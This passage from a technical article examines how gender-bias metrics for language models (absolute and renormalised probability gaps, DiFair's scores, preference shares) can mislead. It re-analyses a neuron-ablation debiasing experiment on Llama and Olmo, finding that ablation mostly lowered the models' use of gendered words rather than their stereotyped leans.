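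Some researchers let positive and negative gaps cancel for part of the calculation. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) compares "he" with "she" in 51 sentence templates for each of 60 occupations. It averages the signed gaps over the templates for each occupation, takes the absolute value of each average, and then averages these values over occupations. A lean towards "she" for nurses therefore can't cancel a lean towards "he" for engineers. Opposite leans in two sentences about nurses still cancel, which makes sense if the question is whether the model links the occupation to a gender overall.

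Absolute gaps can come out too large when researchers estimate probabilities by sampling, as they must with services that return no logprobs. Suppose a model always writes "he" or "she", each with a probability of 0.5. The true gap is zero, but ten completions per sentence seldom split evenly, so the estimated absolute gap averages about 0.25. With 30 completions it still averages about 0.14. Adding more sentences doesn't reduce the error, because every chance difference counts as positive.

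### Differences, ratios and rescaling

A researcher can also divide one probability by the other. In the nurse sentence, "she" is four times as probable as "he", so the ratio is four. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias* uses the base-2 logarithm of such ratios, which rises by one each time the ratio doubles, so a ratio of four gives 2.

The ratio is the same for raw and renormalised probabilities, but the difference isn't. Rescaled to sum to one, "she" and "he" have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.60. If "they" stays among the candidates, the gap is 0.50. For the two gendered words alone, the relationship is

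$$|m - f| = (m + f) \times \frac{|m - f|}{m + f}$$

The raw gap is the total probability of the two gendered words multiplied by their renormalised gap, here 0.50 × 0.60. The total shows how likely the model is to use either word, and the renormalised gap shows how far it leans towards one of them.

For a single sentence, the renormalised gap and the ratio carry the same information, but their averages can behave very differently because the ratio has no upper limit. If a model's probabilities go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the gap rises only from 0.98 to 0.9998, while the base-2 logarithm of the ratio doubles from 6.6 to 13.3. A few sentences on which the model is nearly certain can therefore dominate an average of log ratios.

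After prompts such as "accountant is", Lum and colleagues add up the probabilities of 11 masculine words, including "he", "male" and "boys", and separately those of 11 feminine words. They then divide each sum by the total of the two.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People call a model neutral for at least three reasons:

- It splits its probability evenly between the two genders in each sentence.
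- Its leans balance out over the whole dataset.
- It uses a neutral word such as "they".

These can come apart, as three invented models show.

| Model | Absolute gap | Expected − opposite | P_other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" 0.50 and "he" 0.50 in every sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| "they" 1.00 in every sentence | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The absolute gap measures whether a model splits probability evenly between the masculine and feminine words, which model B does not. A signed gap measures balance over the whole dataset, as does StereoSet's stereotype score, whose ideal value is 50. Measuring the use of neutral words requires P_other or %other and a dataset whose third word is neutral, such as GKnow. The neutrality test that Lum and colleagues adapted counts only masculine and feminine words, so it can't detect "they".

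Veloso and Schütze report that Llama and Olmo rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, so frequent use of "they" is unlikely to explain a small gap in those two models.

### Whether an even split is the right ideal

Suppose a program has to choose pronouns for many real nurses and knows nothing about them except their job. If 85% of nurses are women, as the World Health Organization estimates, and every nurse uses "she" or "he", four simple rules have these results:

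| Rule | Women called "he" | Men called "she" | All nurses given the wrong pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "she" | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| "She" with a probability of 0.85 | 15% | 85% | 25.5% |
| "She" with a probability of 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "they" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Always writing "she" makes fewer mistakes than matching the workforce, although it gives every man the wrong pronoun. The even split makes the most mistakes of the three, but it is the only rule using "she" and "he" that gives women and men the same error rate. Anyone who defends it must therefore care more about equal error rates than about the number of errors.

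"They" avoids the dilemma wherever it is grammatical. An even split between "she" and "he" is at best a substitute for "they" when the sentence is about a real person. A model that moves probability from both pronouns to "they" has improved, even if the ratio of "she" to "he" stays the same.

The case for an even split is stronger in fiction. If people ask a program for 1,000 stories about a nurse, no real person gets the wrong pronoun, and the concern is what readers learn about who can be a nurse. An even split would produce about 500 stories about women and 500 about men. But a program that gave one gender nearly all the probability in each story could produce the same result, if it favored women in half the stories and men in the other half. For fiction, the signed gap for each occupation therefore matters more than the absolute gap in each sentence.

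A program that forecasts how people will write should assign probabilities that match the actual frequencies. Dates make such accuracy harder to separate from bias. One of DiFair's gender-neutral sentences is "Starting in 1958, ___ was an advisory editor of the journal combinatorica." Zakizadeh and colleagues replaced the dates in such sentences with random ones from different periods, going back about 500 years. For most models, earlier dates led to larger gaps between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words. The researchers call the correlation between date and gender spurious. But most people whom Wikipedia describes as holding an office in 1650 were men, so some of the gap reflects a sensible inference about the text, even though an even-split standard counts all of it as bias.

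*Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) scores ten models against both ideals. It calculates how each model divides its probability between the genders in sentences that connect a gendered word, such as "she" or "the uncle", with an occupation. The normative score is the percentage of occupations for which each gender gets between 45% and 55%. The descriptive score is the percentage for which the model agrees with official statistics on whether the occupation is mostly female, mostly male or balanced.

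With British statistics, RoBERTa-large scored 0.00 on the normative measure and 34.56 on the descriptive one. The whole 34.56 comes from occupations in which most workers are women. The model classified none of the male-dominated or balanced occupations correctly. A model that leaned towards women for every occupation would get exactly this result if women dominated 34.56% of the occupations on the list. The smaller RoBERTa-base has the same descriptive score, also entirely from female-dominated occupations, so the likely explanation is that both models lean towards women regardless of occupation. A model can therefore partly match real-world frequencies without having learned them.

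Human judgement is another possible standard. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) had annotators label sentence pairs by the direction of their gender bias. They treated a pronoun's probability as the model's confidence and tested its calibration. In a well-calibrated model, choices with a probability of 80% match the annotators' labels about 80% of the time. On GenderLex, a dataset whose sentences end in the pronoun, Llama-3.1-8B's choices matched the labels in 73% of cases, with an average calibration error of 0.11. Gemma-2-9B's choices matched in 62%, with an error of 0.33.

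Sabir and colleagues interpret good calibration as a sign of fairness, but the score measures how well a model's confidence fits human stereotypes. A model that gave the stereotypical pronoun a probability of 1 in every sentence would agree with the annotators every time and have a calibration error of zero, even though the gap between the two probabilities would be as large as possible.

A gap of zero is a reasonable aim when the sentence leaves gender open, the model has to choose between "she" and "he", and a reader would take the pronoun as a statement about the person. If any of these conditions is not met, a larger gap can be better.

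### DiFair's scores

A sentence that specifies a gender is the clearest case for a large gap. DiFair's scoring system rewards a large gap there and a small one in neutral sentences. Zakizadeh and colleagues use the absolute gap between the most probable masculine and feminine words. With $N_s$ gender-specific and $N_n$ gender-neutral sentences, the three scores are

$$GSS = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} |m_j - f_j| \qquad GNS = 1 - \frac{1}{N_n}\sum_{j=1}^{N_n} |m_j - f_j|$$

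$$GIS = \frac{2 \times GSS \times GNS}{GSS + GNS}$$

GSS, GNS and GIS stand for gender-specific score, gender-neutral score and gender invariance score. GIS is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low whenever either of them is low. A model that splits its probability evenly in every sentence has a GNS of 1 and a GSS of 0. Its GIS is therefore 0, while the arithmetic mean of the two scores would be 0.5.

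Zakizadeh and colleagues designed the scores partly in response to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal preference share is 50%. They object that an extremely biased model can reach 50% by combining strong stereotypes with equally strong anti-stereotypes. DiFair's scores fix this problem by penalising leans in both directions. If model B's probabilities were as extreme in DiFair's sentences, it would have a GNS of only 0.02 and a GIS of about 0.04.

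Another problem is that the GSS doesn't check whether the model chose the right gender. For "So the gentleman was let go from ___ contract", a model gets the same credit for giving "her" a probability of 0.99 as for giving it to "his". A model that chose the wrong gender with certainty in every gender-specific sentence, and split its probability evenly in every neutral one, would have a perfect GIS. A model is unlikely to fail this way, but a masculine default is common, and a model with that default gets full credit for a confident "he" where the answer is "she". To prevent this, DiFair would need an expected gender for each gender-specific sentence.

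The 2023 results below are of historical interest, since the models are small masked models from 2018 to 2020. The scores are percentages.

| Model | GSS | GNS | GIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.95 | 63.66 | 60.67 |
| BERT-large | 65.22 | 58.42 | 61.63 |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.77 | 73.49 | 64.69 |
| XLNet-large | 57.32 | 89.93 | 70.01 |
| ALBERT-base | 25.26 | 95.66 | 39.96 |
| DistilBERT | 29.67 | 93.33 | 45.02 |
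| DistilRoBERTa | 32.40 | 93.49 | 48.12 |

XLNet-large had the highest GIS of the 12 models. A human annotator scored 93.85, but under easier conditions. The annotator chose four words from a list of gendered words and divided the probability among them, whereas a model can also give probability to words such as "the" or "a".

The two models at the bottom were made by distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT's GNS is 30 points higher than BERT-base's, but its GSS is 28 points lower. DistilRoBERTa's GNS is 20 points higher than RoBERTa-base's, and its GSS is 25 points lower. Testing only on neutral sentences would make distillation appear to remove gender bias.

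Zakizadeh and colleagues then checked how often each model's first choice for the blank in a gender-specific sentence was a word on the gendered lists, even one of the wrong gender. The share fell from 80% for BERT-base to 58% for DistilBERT, and from 80% for RoBERTa-base to 66% for DistilRoBERTa. They conclude that the distilled models probably looked fairer because they gave gendered words less probability, which limited how large the difference between masculine and feminine words could be.

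This explanation works only if the scores use raw probabilities, because rescaling would remove the effect. Zakizadeh and colleagues describe the probabilities as a distribution over the possible gendered nouns, which could mean they rescaled them.

Even with raw probabilities, the explanation may be incomplete. If distillation had reduced the probability of all gendered words by the same factor in all sentences, both gaps would have shrunk in the same proportion. From BERT-base to DistilBERT, the gap fell by about half on gender-specific sentences (from 57.95 to 29.67) but by about four fifths on neutral sentences (from 36.34 to 6.67). Either gendered words lost much more probability in neutral sentences, or the model's lean towards one gender also became smaller. The check on first choices can't settle this because it covered only gender-specific sentences.

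### A small gap from low confidence

An invented model C gives "he" a probability of 0.02 and "she" 0.01 after "The nurse wished that". The gap is 0.01, smaller than the 0.02 gap between model A's probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, even though model C makes "he" twice as likely as "she".

| | More probable word | Less probable word | Raw gap | Total | Renormalised gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
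| Model A | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| Model C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 2.00 |

Model C has the smaller raw gap, so it counts as more neutral than model A by that measure, even though it makes one word twice as likely as the other and model A barely favours either. If model C had the same gap in every neutral sentence in DiFair, its GNS would be 99%.

A raw gap can't exceed the total probability of the two words, so a model that rarely uses gendered words can't have a large one. Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that Δ can be interpreted as "a metric of neutrality or confidence" in the model's choice between genders. When Δ fell after they disabled some of the models' neurons, they attributed the fall to lower confidence.

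Whether the renormalised gap is the correct one depends on where the other 97% of model C's probability goes. If it goes to "they", a reader would almost never see the two-to-one lean, and calling the model neutral would be fair. If it goes to words that make no sense, the model is worse at English. It could also go to "the", as in "The nurse wished that the shift would end", which is good English and doesn't indicate the nurse's gender.

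### Reporting the total and the expected word's share

One remedy is to report the total gendered probability next to the raw gap. Model C's total of 0.03 shows that its small gap isn't good evidence of balance. Totals would also help explain why, in DiFair's results, BERT-base has a GNS of 51.51 on sentences from Wikipedia and 83.62 on sentences from Reddit. Without them, we can't tell whether BERT-base leans less toward one gender on the Reddit sentences or merely gives gendered words less probability there.

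However, a low total doesn't show where the rest of the probability went. P_other can show whether it went to "they", but distinguishing "the" from nonsense requires looking at the model's most probable words.

Averaging across sentences can also hide the lean. Suppose a model gives the two gendered words probabilities of 0.45 and 0.45 in one sentence, and 0.10 and 0 in another. The model is balanced in the first sentence and completely one-sided in the second, but the average total of 0.50 and the average gap of 0.05 together suggest a slight lean in both.

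Calculating the expected word's share in each sentence before averaging reveals this. The share is

$$\frac{P(\text{expected})}{P(\text{expected}) + P(\text{opposite})}$$

An even split gives a share of 0.50. Model C's share is 0.67 if the expected word is more probable and 0.33 if it is less probable. Opposite leans can still cancel when shares are averaged, as they do for model B. The renormalised gap is twice the share's distance from 0.50, so it doesn't show which word is more probable. DiFair has no expected words, but the masculine word's share works the same way.

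Because the share is renormalised, it does not show how rarely a model would use either word. This may matter for Lum and colleagues' prompts. Few writers would continue "accountant is" with "his", "girl" or most of the other words on the lists, so both sums are presumably small.

Reporting both the total probability of the two words and each word's share of that total separates the model's confidence from its preference between the words. Neither measure is enough alone. For any single test sentence, the two completely determine the raw gap, so a researcher who reports both can omit the gap without losing information.

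### The gaps for Llama and Olmo

Veloso and Schütze report these values of Δ for the unmodified models, multiplied by 100:

| Sentences | Llama-3.1-8b | Olmo-7b |
|---|---|---|
| GKnow, stereotypical | 21.81 | 17.09 |
| GKnow, factual | 43.77 | 40.01 |
| DiFair, gender-neutral | 6.48 | 9.63 |
| DiFair, gender-specific | 45.57 | 48.26 |

Both models have much larger gaps where the sentence determines the gender, which is the right pattern. Veloso and Schütze mention a GIS but don't report it. Calculated from the DiFair rows, it is about 61 for Llama and about 63 for Olmo. These figures come from only 112 of DiFair's 2,506 sentences, so they don't show how the two models would rank against those tested in 2023.

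The GKnow values can't be on the same scale as P_exp and P_opp. On the stereotypical prompts, Llama's P_exp is 67.66 and its P_opp is 28.90. In each sentence, one of these two words is the masculine one and the other is the feminine one, so the absolute gap is the same whichever way the researcher subtracts. An average of absolute differences is never smaller than the difference of the averages. Writing $e_j$ and $o_j$ for the probabilities of the expected and opposite words,

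$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |e_j - o_j| \ \geq\ \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (e_j - o_j)\right| = 67.66 - 28.90 = 38.76$$

An absolute gap on that scale would therefore be at least 38.76, but the reported value is 21.81. The other three GKnow values are also too small. Llama's factual gap would have to be at least 84.32, and Olmo's two gaps at least 37.04 and 82.12.

A signed gap could be smaller than these limits, but it doesn't fit the figure reported for the factual prompts. If half of the subjects are feminine and half masculine, the differences mostly cancel. Llama's expected word leads by 84.32 points on average. The lead for one gender can't exceed 100, so the lead for the other must be at least 68.64. The signed average is half the difference between the two leads, which is at most 15.68, far below the reported 43.77.

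The most likely explanation is that Δ is an absolute gap between raw probabilities, while P_exp and P_opp are renormalised. The raw figures in the paper's appendix roughly support this. Llama ranks the expected word first in every factual test prompt, so its raw gap there can't exceed that word's raw probability. On the factual training prompts, Veloso and Schütze report probabilities for the expected word that average 39% when each of the 12 groups of prompts counts equally. This is slightly too low for a gap of 43.77. But the reported percentages fit a test set of 182 factual prompts, while 12 full groups of 20 would make 240, which suggests that some groups are incomplete. The incomplete groups probably ask for a gender word, since the groups that do have only four templates. Gender-word groups also have the lowest probabilities, so if the test set has fewer of their prompts, its average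 should be higher than 39%.

On this reading, Llama's factual gap is only 43.77 partly because many of the prompts have other natural continuations, which take up some of the raw probability. The figure doesn't mean that the model treats a sister as only somewhat likely to be a woman.

Olmo and Llama lean towards the stereotype almost equally, because the ratio of P_exp to P_opp is about the same in both models. Their stereotypical gaps therefore need the same caution, since Olmo's gap of 17.09 makes it seem more neutral than Llama, whose gap is 21.81.

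On the stereotypical training prompts, Llama gives the expected word an average raw probability of 22.3% and Olmo gives it 17.4%, with the four groups weighted equally. Olmo's average is 78% of Llama's, and its gap is also 78% of Llama's. The match may be partly luck, since the two comparisons use different prompts, but it suggests that Olmo's gap is smaller because it uses gendered words less often in these sentences.

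## One experiment read through all the measures

Veloso and Schütze used their measures to test neuron ablation, which is meant to reduce bias by switching off the neurons that contribute most to stereotypical predictions. Ablation needs no retraining, and earlier studies had reported good results with it. In Llama and Olmo, it mostly made the models less likely to use gendered words at all, even though it looks successful on several of the measures.

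### Finding the neurons and switching them off

A neuron here is a hidden unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers. For each token the model processes, every neuron computes a number, called its activation, which affects the scores of the possible next tokens. Llama-3.1-8b has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero.

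Veloso and Schütze chose the neurons with a technique called integrated gradients. A gradient describes how fast the probability of the expected word changes as a neuron's activation changes. It can differ from one activation to another, so the technique calculates it at 20 evenly spaced points between zero and the neuron's actual activation $\bar{w}$, averages the results and multiplies by $\bar{w}$:

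$$\text{Attr}(w) = \frac{\bar{w}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\left(\frac{k}{m}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

Here $m$ is the number of points, and $P(x)$ is the probability of the expected word when the neuron's activation is $x$. Adding up the small changes gives the total change, so the score is approximately $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$. If the expected word has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.28 when the neuron's activation is zero, the neuron's score is about 0.02.

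Veloso and Schütze calculated these scores on training prompts in which the model must supply a gender word after a stereotypical subject, because a developer who wanted to remove stereotypes would probably start with these prompts. They set the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero and repeated the tests on GKnow, StereoSet and DiFair.

The score depends only on the expected word, so a neuron that makes both "female" and "male" more probable after any question about gender can score highly. Zeroing that neuron would lower the raw probability of the expected word without weakening the stereotype.

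Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Devil is in the Neurons* that bias lies in the difference between two groups, so they chose neurons using the absolute gap between the probabilities of two words, such as "female" and "male", instead of the probability of one word. In FairBERTa, a masked model that other researchers had already trained to be less biased, zeroing the chosen neurons reduced the gap by 23% on one set of gender prompts, and doubling their activations increased it by 29%. But the absolute gap also shrinks when both words become less probable, so this method can still pick neurons that only make gender words more probable.

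### Llama's stereotypical prompts with 50 neurons at zero

These are the results for Llama on GKnow's stereotypical prompts, with Δ multiplied by 100 and everything else in percent:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_exp | 67.66 | 47.03 | −20.63 |
| P_opp | 28.90 | 23.81 | −5.09 |
| P_other | 3.43 | 29.16 | +25.73 |
| %exp | 78.75 | 52.50 | −26.25 |
| %opp | 21.25 | 17.50 | −3.75 |
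| %other | 0.00 | 30.00 | +30.00 |
| Δ | 21.81 | 7.45 | −14.36 |

A researcher who reported only P_exp could say that stereotypical predictions had fallen by 30%. The reduction would be a third with %exp and two thirds with Δ.

The drop in P_opp is the first sign that something is wrong with these claims. P_opp should have risen if the model had become more likely to treat a nurse as a man or a pilot as a woman. The third word gained all the probability that the two gendered words lost.

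The expected word's share of the gendered probability removes the effect of the third word:

$$\frac{67.66}{67.66 + 28.90} = 70\% \qquad \frac{47.03}{47.03 + 23.81} = 66\%$$

An even split would be 50%, so ablation removed less than a fifth of the preference for the stereotype. If the two gendered words had lost probability to the third word in proportion to their original probabilities, P_exp would still have fallen to 49.6. The rise of the third word accounts for about 18 points of the 21-point fall, and a weaker preference for the stereotype accounts for fewer than three.

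This share comes from the published averages, so it could differ from the average of the individual sentences' shares, but the preference shares support the same conclusion. If the test set has 80 stereotypical prompts, as the percentages suggest, the expected word ranked first in 63 prompts before ablation and 42 after. The opposite word fell from 17 to 14, and the third word rose from none to 24. Among the prompts where a gendered word ranked first, the expected word did so in 79% before ablation and 75% after.

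Δ fell much further because it appears to use raw probabilities, so it also shrinks when the model gives gendered words less probability. Judging by the averages, the renormalised gap shrank by only about 18%, so the total probability of the two gendered words would have to fall by more than half to explain a 66% drop in Δ. This estimate is rough because multiplying averages isn't the same as averaging products.

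The results support the claim that Llama gives stereotypical words less probability, but offer little support for the claim that it has stopped associating nurses with women. The rise in P_other would be an improvement if the model had switched to acceptable neutral wording, but "they" and "person" often don't fit GKnow's prompts.

### Where Olmo's probability went

P_exp, P_opp and P_other add up to 100 before and after ablation, so they can't show probability moving to words outside the candidates. Veloso and Schütze examined this separately in Olmo. They took the ten most probable next tokens for each prompt that asks for a pronoun after a stereotypical subject, zeroed five neurons, and counted the parts of speech before and after. The largest categories were:

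| Kind of token | Unmodified | Five neurons at zero | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 308 | 130 | −178 |
| Verbs in their base form | 232 | 344 | +112 |
| Determiners | 75 | 81 | +6 |
| Adverbs | 44 | 80 | +36 |
| Adjectives | 35 | 48 | +13 |

"She", "he" and "they" are all personal pronouns, so a switch from gendered to neutral pronouns can't explain the fall from 308 to 130. Ablation pushed many pronouns out of the top ten, and verbs took most of their places, even though a base-form verb makes no sense after "The nurse is nice, isn't".

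The counts give the tenth token the same weight as the first, so they don't show how much probability moved. They also come from zeroing five neurons, not the 10 or 50 in the main results. Still, they are direct evidence that ablation can reduce pronoun use in general, which would shrink the raw gap between "he" and "she" even if the model's stereotypes stayed the same.

### The loss of factual gender

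A successful method would bring the expected word's share close to 50% on stereotypical prompts and leave it unchanged on factual ones such as "The sister is nice, isn't". Zeroing 50 neurons did neither. On factual prompts, Llama's P_exp fell from 91.49 to 79.86, its P_opp rose from 7.17 to 12.38, and its %exp fell from 100 to 89.56. The model put the wrong gender first on ten of the 182 factual prompts and the neutral word first on nine, after making no such mistakes before.

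The expected word's shares, in percent, show that the lean towards the correct gender weakened along with the lean towards the stereotype:

| Model | Stereotypical, before | Stereotypical, after | Factual, before | Factual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 70.1 | 66.4 | 92.7 | 86.6 |
| Olmo-7b | 70.5 | 64.4 | 91.9 | 86.0 |

The two leans start at different sizes, so comparing them by the logarithm of the odds of the expected word over the opposite one is fairer. By that measure, Llama's lean shrank by 20% on stereotypical prompts and 27% on factual ones, while Olmo's shrank by 32% and 25%, respectively. The neurons seem to affect gender in general rather than stereotypes specifically.

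Veloso and Schütze call this entanglement, meaning that the models use many of the same parts for stereotypical and factual gender. Their analysis of circuits, the larger networks of connections behind a prediction, also supports this, as do the lists of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each kind of prompt. When the models predict a gender word, the stereotypical and factual-noun lists share 57 neurons in Llama and 76 in Olmo. When they predict a pronoun, the lists share 70 in Llama and 84 in Olmo.

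One neuron in Olmo's last layer is among those important for predicting pronouns after gender words, names, factual nouns and stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze examined which tokens it makes more or less likely, and found "spokesman" and "handsome" at one end and "she", "her" and "woman" at the other. Zeroing such a neuron affects the model's predictions for both stereotyped words such as "nurse" and gender words such as "sister".

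DiFair reveals the same damage. The table gives its gender-specific, gender-neutral and combined scores, calculated from the published gaps:

| Model | Neurons at zero | GSS | GNS | GIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0 | 45.57 | 93.52 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 10 | 40.31 | 94.16 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 50 | 15.30 | 97.77 | 26.5 |
| Olmo-7b | 0 | 48.26 | 90.37 | 62.9 |
| Olmo-7b | 10 | 39.17 | 92.19 | 55.0 |
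| Olmo-7b | 50 | 26.74 | 95.22 | 41.8 |

With ten of Llama's neurons set to zero, the neutral score rose slightly, though not significantly, while the specific score fell by five points. A test that used only neutral sentences would have shown a small improvement or no change. With 50 neurons set to zero, Llama's average gap fell to about 34% of its original size in both kinds of sentence. The same drop would occur if every gendered word lost the same proportion of its probability, with no change in the lean.

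StereoSet wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it doesn't test factual gender. Setting 50 of Llama's neurons to zero raises the approximate ICAT score, calculated from the preference shares, from 40 to 46. The unrelated word comes first in 17 of the 104 items instead of 15. A researcher who used only StereoSet could therefore report a modest reduction in bias with almost no loss of language modeling ability.

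Other methods of reducing bias have had similar side effects. Zakizadeh and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on extra text with the genders swapped. In BERT-base, it raised the neutral score from 63.91 to 86.44 but lowered the specific score from 58.02 to 34.05, so the combined score fell from 60.82 to 48.85. Not every method lowers the combined score. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, raised RoBERTa-base's from 64.78 to 66.37.

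### Results that depend on the measure

Some of the smaller interventions lead to opposite conclusions depending on the measure. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed ten of Llama's neurons, P_exp on stereotypical prompts fell significantly, from 67.66 to 63.59. But the expected word's share of the gendered probability rose slightly, from 70.1% to 70.7%, because the opposite word lost proportionally more. Judged by P_exp alone, the intervention seems to reduce bias, but the balance between the genders did not improve.

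They also tried mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average instead of zero. With ten neurons in Llama, P_exp fell by 1.21 points, which was not significant, while %exp rose by 3.75 points, or three prompts out of 80. The two results are compatible, because a few near-ties can flip towards the stereotype while the expected word loses probability in other sentences, but neither is good evidence of a change in bias.

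With 50 neurons, the two kinds of ablation left Llama with almost exactly the same lean on stereotypical prompts but very different scores:

| Llama-3.1-8b | P_exp | P_other | %exp | Δ | Expected word's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.66 | 3.43 | 78.75 | 21.81 | 70.1% |
| 50 neurons at their average | 61.52 | 7.33 | 68.75 | 18.44 | 66.4% |
| 50 neurons at zero | 47.03 | 29.16 | 52.50 | 7.45 | 66.4% |

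Zeroing looks far more effective than using the average on P_exp, %exp and Δ. Based on the shares, its extra effect seems to have come from moving probability away from both genders. Using the average also did less damage to Llama's factual predictions, where P_exp fell to 88.20, compared with 79.86 after zeroing.

In Olmo, mean ablation did much more damage than zeroing. Factual P_exp fell from 90.07 to 57.53 with mean ablation and to 82.80 with zeroing. Mean ablation also raised the average probability of StereoSet's unrelated words from 7.82% to 20.51%. Veloso and Schütze point out that either replacement can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from the intervention itself and not from the loss of information about gender.

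In the last variant, Veloso and Schütze tried to avoid entanglement by zeroing only neurons that were on the stereotypical list and not on the others. With 50 of these neurons at zero, Llama's P_exp rose by 0.30 points and its P_opp fell by 0.23, both significantly, so the model moved very slightly towards the stereotype. No preference share changed. The neurons with a large effect were apparently those also involved in factual predictions, which is some of the experiment's best evidence for entanglement.

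A change of 0.30 points is significant while a fall of 1.21 is not, probably because the test compares each sentence with itself before and after. A tiny change is then significant if nearly all the scores move in the same direction, and a larger one may not be if they move in different directions. A significant change may still be too small for anyone to notice.

### The control and the limits of the experiment

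To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Veloso and Schütze zeroed 10 or 50 random neurons in Llama. No average probability changed by more than 0.02 points, so zeroing just any 50 neurons doesn't have the same effect. But this control is easy to pass, because most of the 459,000 neurons probably matter little for any one prompt. Zeroing neurons that are important for an unrelated task would be a harder test of whether the effect is specific to gender.

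Other researchers' results depend heavily on how they chose the neurons and what they tested afterwards. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found that ablation barely changed how likely GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 were to produce stereotypes. One of the methods trained a separate classifier to recognise stereotypical sentences from activations in the models' attention layers, then zeroed the neurons that helped the classifier most. A neuron can help a classifier even if the language model barely uses that neuron's information to predict the next word.

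*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing "biased neurons" reduced stereotypes with minimal impact on software-engineering tasks. This result doesn't contradict GKnow's, because a model could keep its performance on those tasks and still lose the ability to predict the right pronoun for "sister".

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. The researchers looked for neurons that were more active for one category of sentence (feminine, masculine or neutral) than for the other two. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B rewrite sentences in a chosen category, with the neurons for the other categories masked. This controlled gendered wording more precisely than two earlier methods, with fewer words from the wrong category. But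 separating feminine from masculine wording is a different task from separating "nurse" from "sister", both of which make "she" more likely.

The GKnow experiment covers only English and two fairly small models. Its stereotypes concern occupations and personal traits, and its test sets are so small that four prompts move a stereotypical preference share by five points. Veloso and Schütze also don't split the results after ablation by the subject's gender, so the averages could hide a stronger masculine default. The damage to factual gender is still well supported, because every change in P_exp on factual prompts and in the gap on DiFair's gender-specific sentences was significant in both models, whether 10 or 50 neurons were set to zero.

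## What can be compared across datasets

Veloso and Schütze ran the same formulas on sentences from GKnow, StereoSet and DiFair, so it is tempting to read their results side by side. The argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. A prediction metric needs only a model's outputs.
2. Those outputs come in common units, because every word's probability lies between 0 and 1.
3. Any dataset that designates the words to look up can supply them.
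4. Researchers can therefore apply one formula to many datasets and compare the results.

A researcher can apply the same bias formula to different datasets, but this doesn't guarantee that the scores mean the same thing on each.

### Testing the premises

A prediction metric uses a model's outputs and doesn't need access to its vectors, but calculating P_exp also requires someone to decide which word is expected, such as "she" after "the gentle person". Veloso and Schütze took their stereotypical adjectives from a 2011 study of wording in job advertisements, while StereoSet's stereotypes came from crowdworkers. A model's P_exp can differ between the two datasets simply because these sources differ on what the stereotypes are.

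Raw probabilities can differ greatly in scale even within one dataset. In the same dataset, Llama gave "she" an average raw probability of 0.79 after feminine first names, but gave stereotypical words such as "nurse" an average of 0.0004 after feminine pronouns, nearly 2,000 times lower. The difference mostly reflects how many words can follow "She is a".

Renormalising removes this problem but makes the score depend on the third word. If a competent model has no preference between the expected and the opposite word, its P_exp will be close to 50% when the third word is nonsense, as in StereoSet, but could be 33% or lower when the third word is an acceptable "they".

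The measure also depends on how the compared words are chosen. GKnow's gap compares the probabilities of a fixed pair of words, while DiFair's compares those of the most probable word from each gender's list. Suppose a model continues "Everyone admired the old" with "king" at probability 0.10, "queen" at 0.01, "man" at 0.04 and "woman" at 0.09.

| Words compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| "king" and "queen" | 0.09 towards the masculine word |
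| "man" and "woman" | 0.05 towards the feminine word |
| The most probable word from each list | 0.01 towards the masculine word |

All three rows subtract one probability from another, and all three use the same predictions.

### Nearly equal scores on GKnow and StereoSet

Llama's P_exp is almost the same on GKnow's stereotypical prompts as on StereoSet, but its other results are not:

| Llama-3.1-8b | GKnow, stereotypical | StereoSet |
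|---|---|---|
| P_exp | 67.66 | 65.26 |
| %exp | 78.75 | 65.38 |
| Fall in P_exp with 50 neurons at zero | 20.63 | 2.66 (not significant) |

The two P_exp values measure different things because the model has to supply a gender in these GKnow prompts and a trait in StereoSet items such as the one about girls.

The ablation results make it hard to treat the two scores as measurements of one tendency, since weakening that tendency should have lowered both. Part of the difference is unsurprising, because Veloso and Schütze chose the neurons using GKnow's own training prompts. Still, the fall on one dataset could not have been predicted from the fall on the other, even though the starting values were less than three points apart. Veloso and Schütze caution that direct comparison across datasets can be misleading, because the datasets differ in content, structure and definition of bias.

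### Rebalancing the Bias in Bios test set

Orgad and Belinkov showed in 2022 how much a result can change even when the model and the formula stay the same. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies from which a system predicts which of 28 occupations each person has. The occupations are unbalanced by gender, and more than 90% of the nurses are women.

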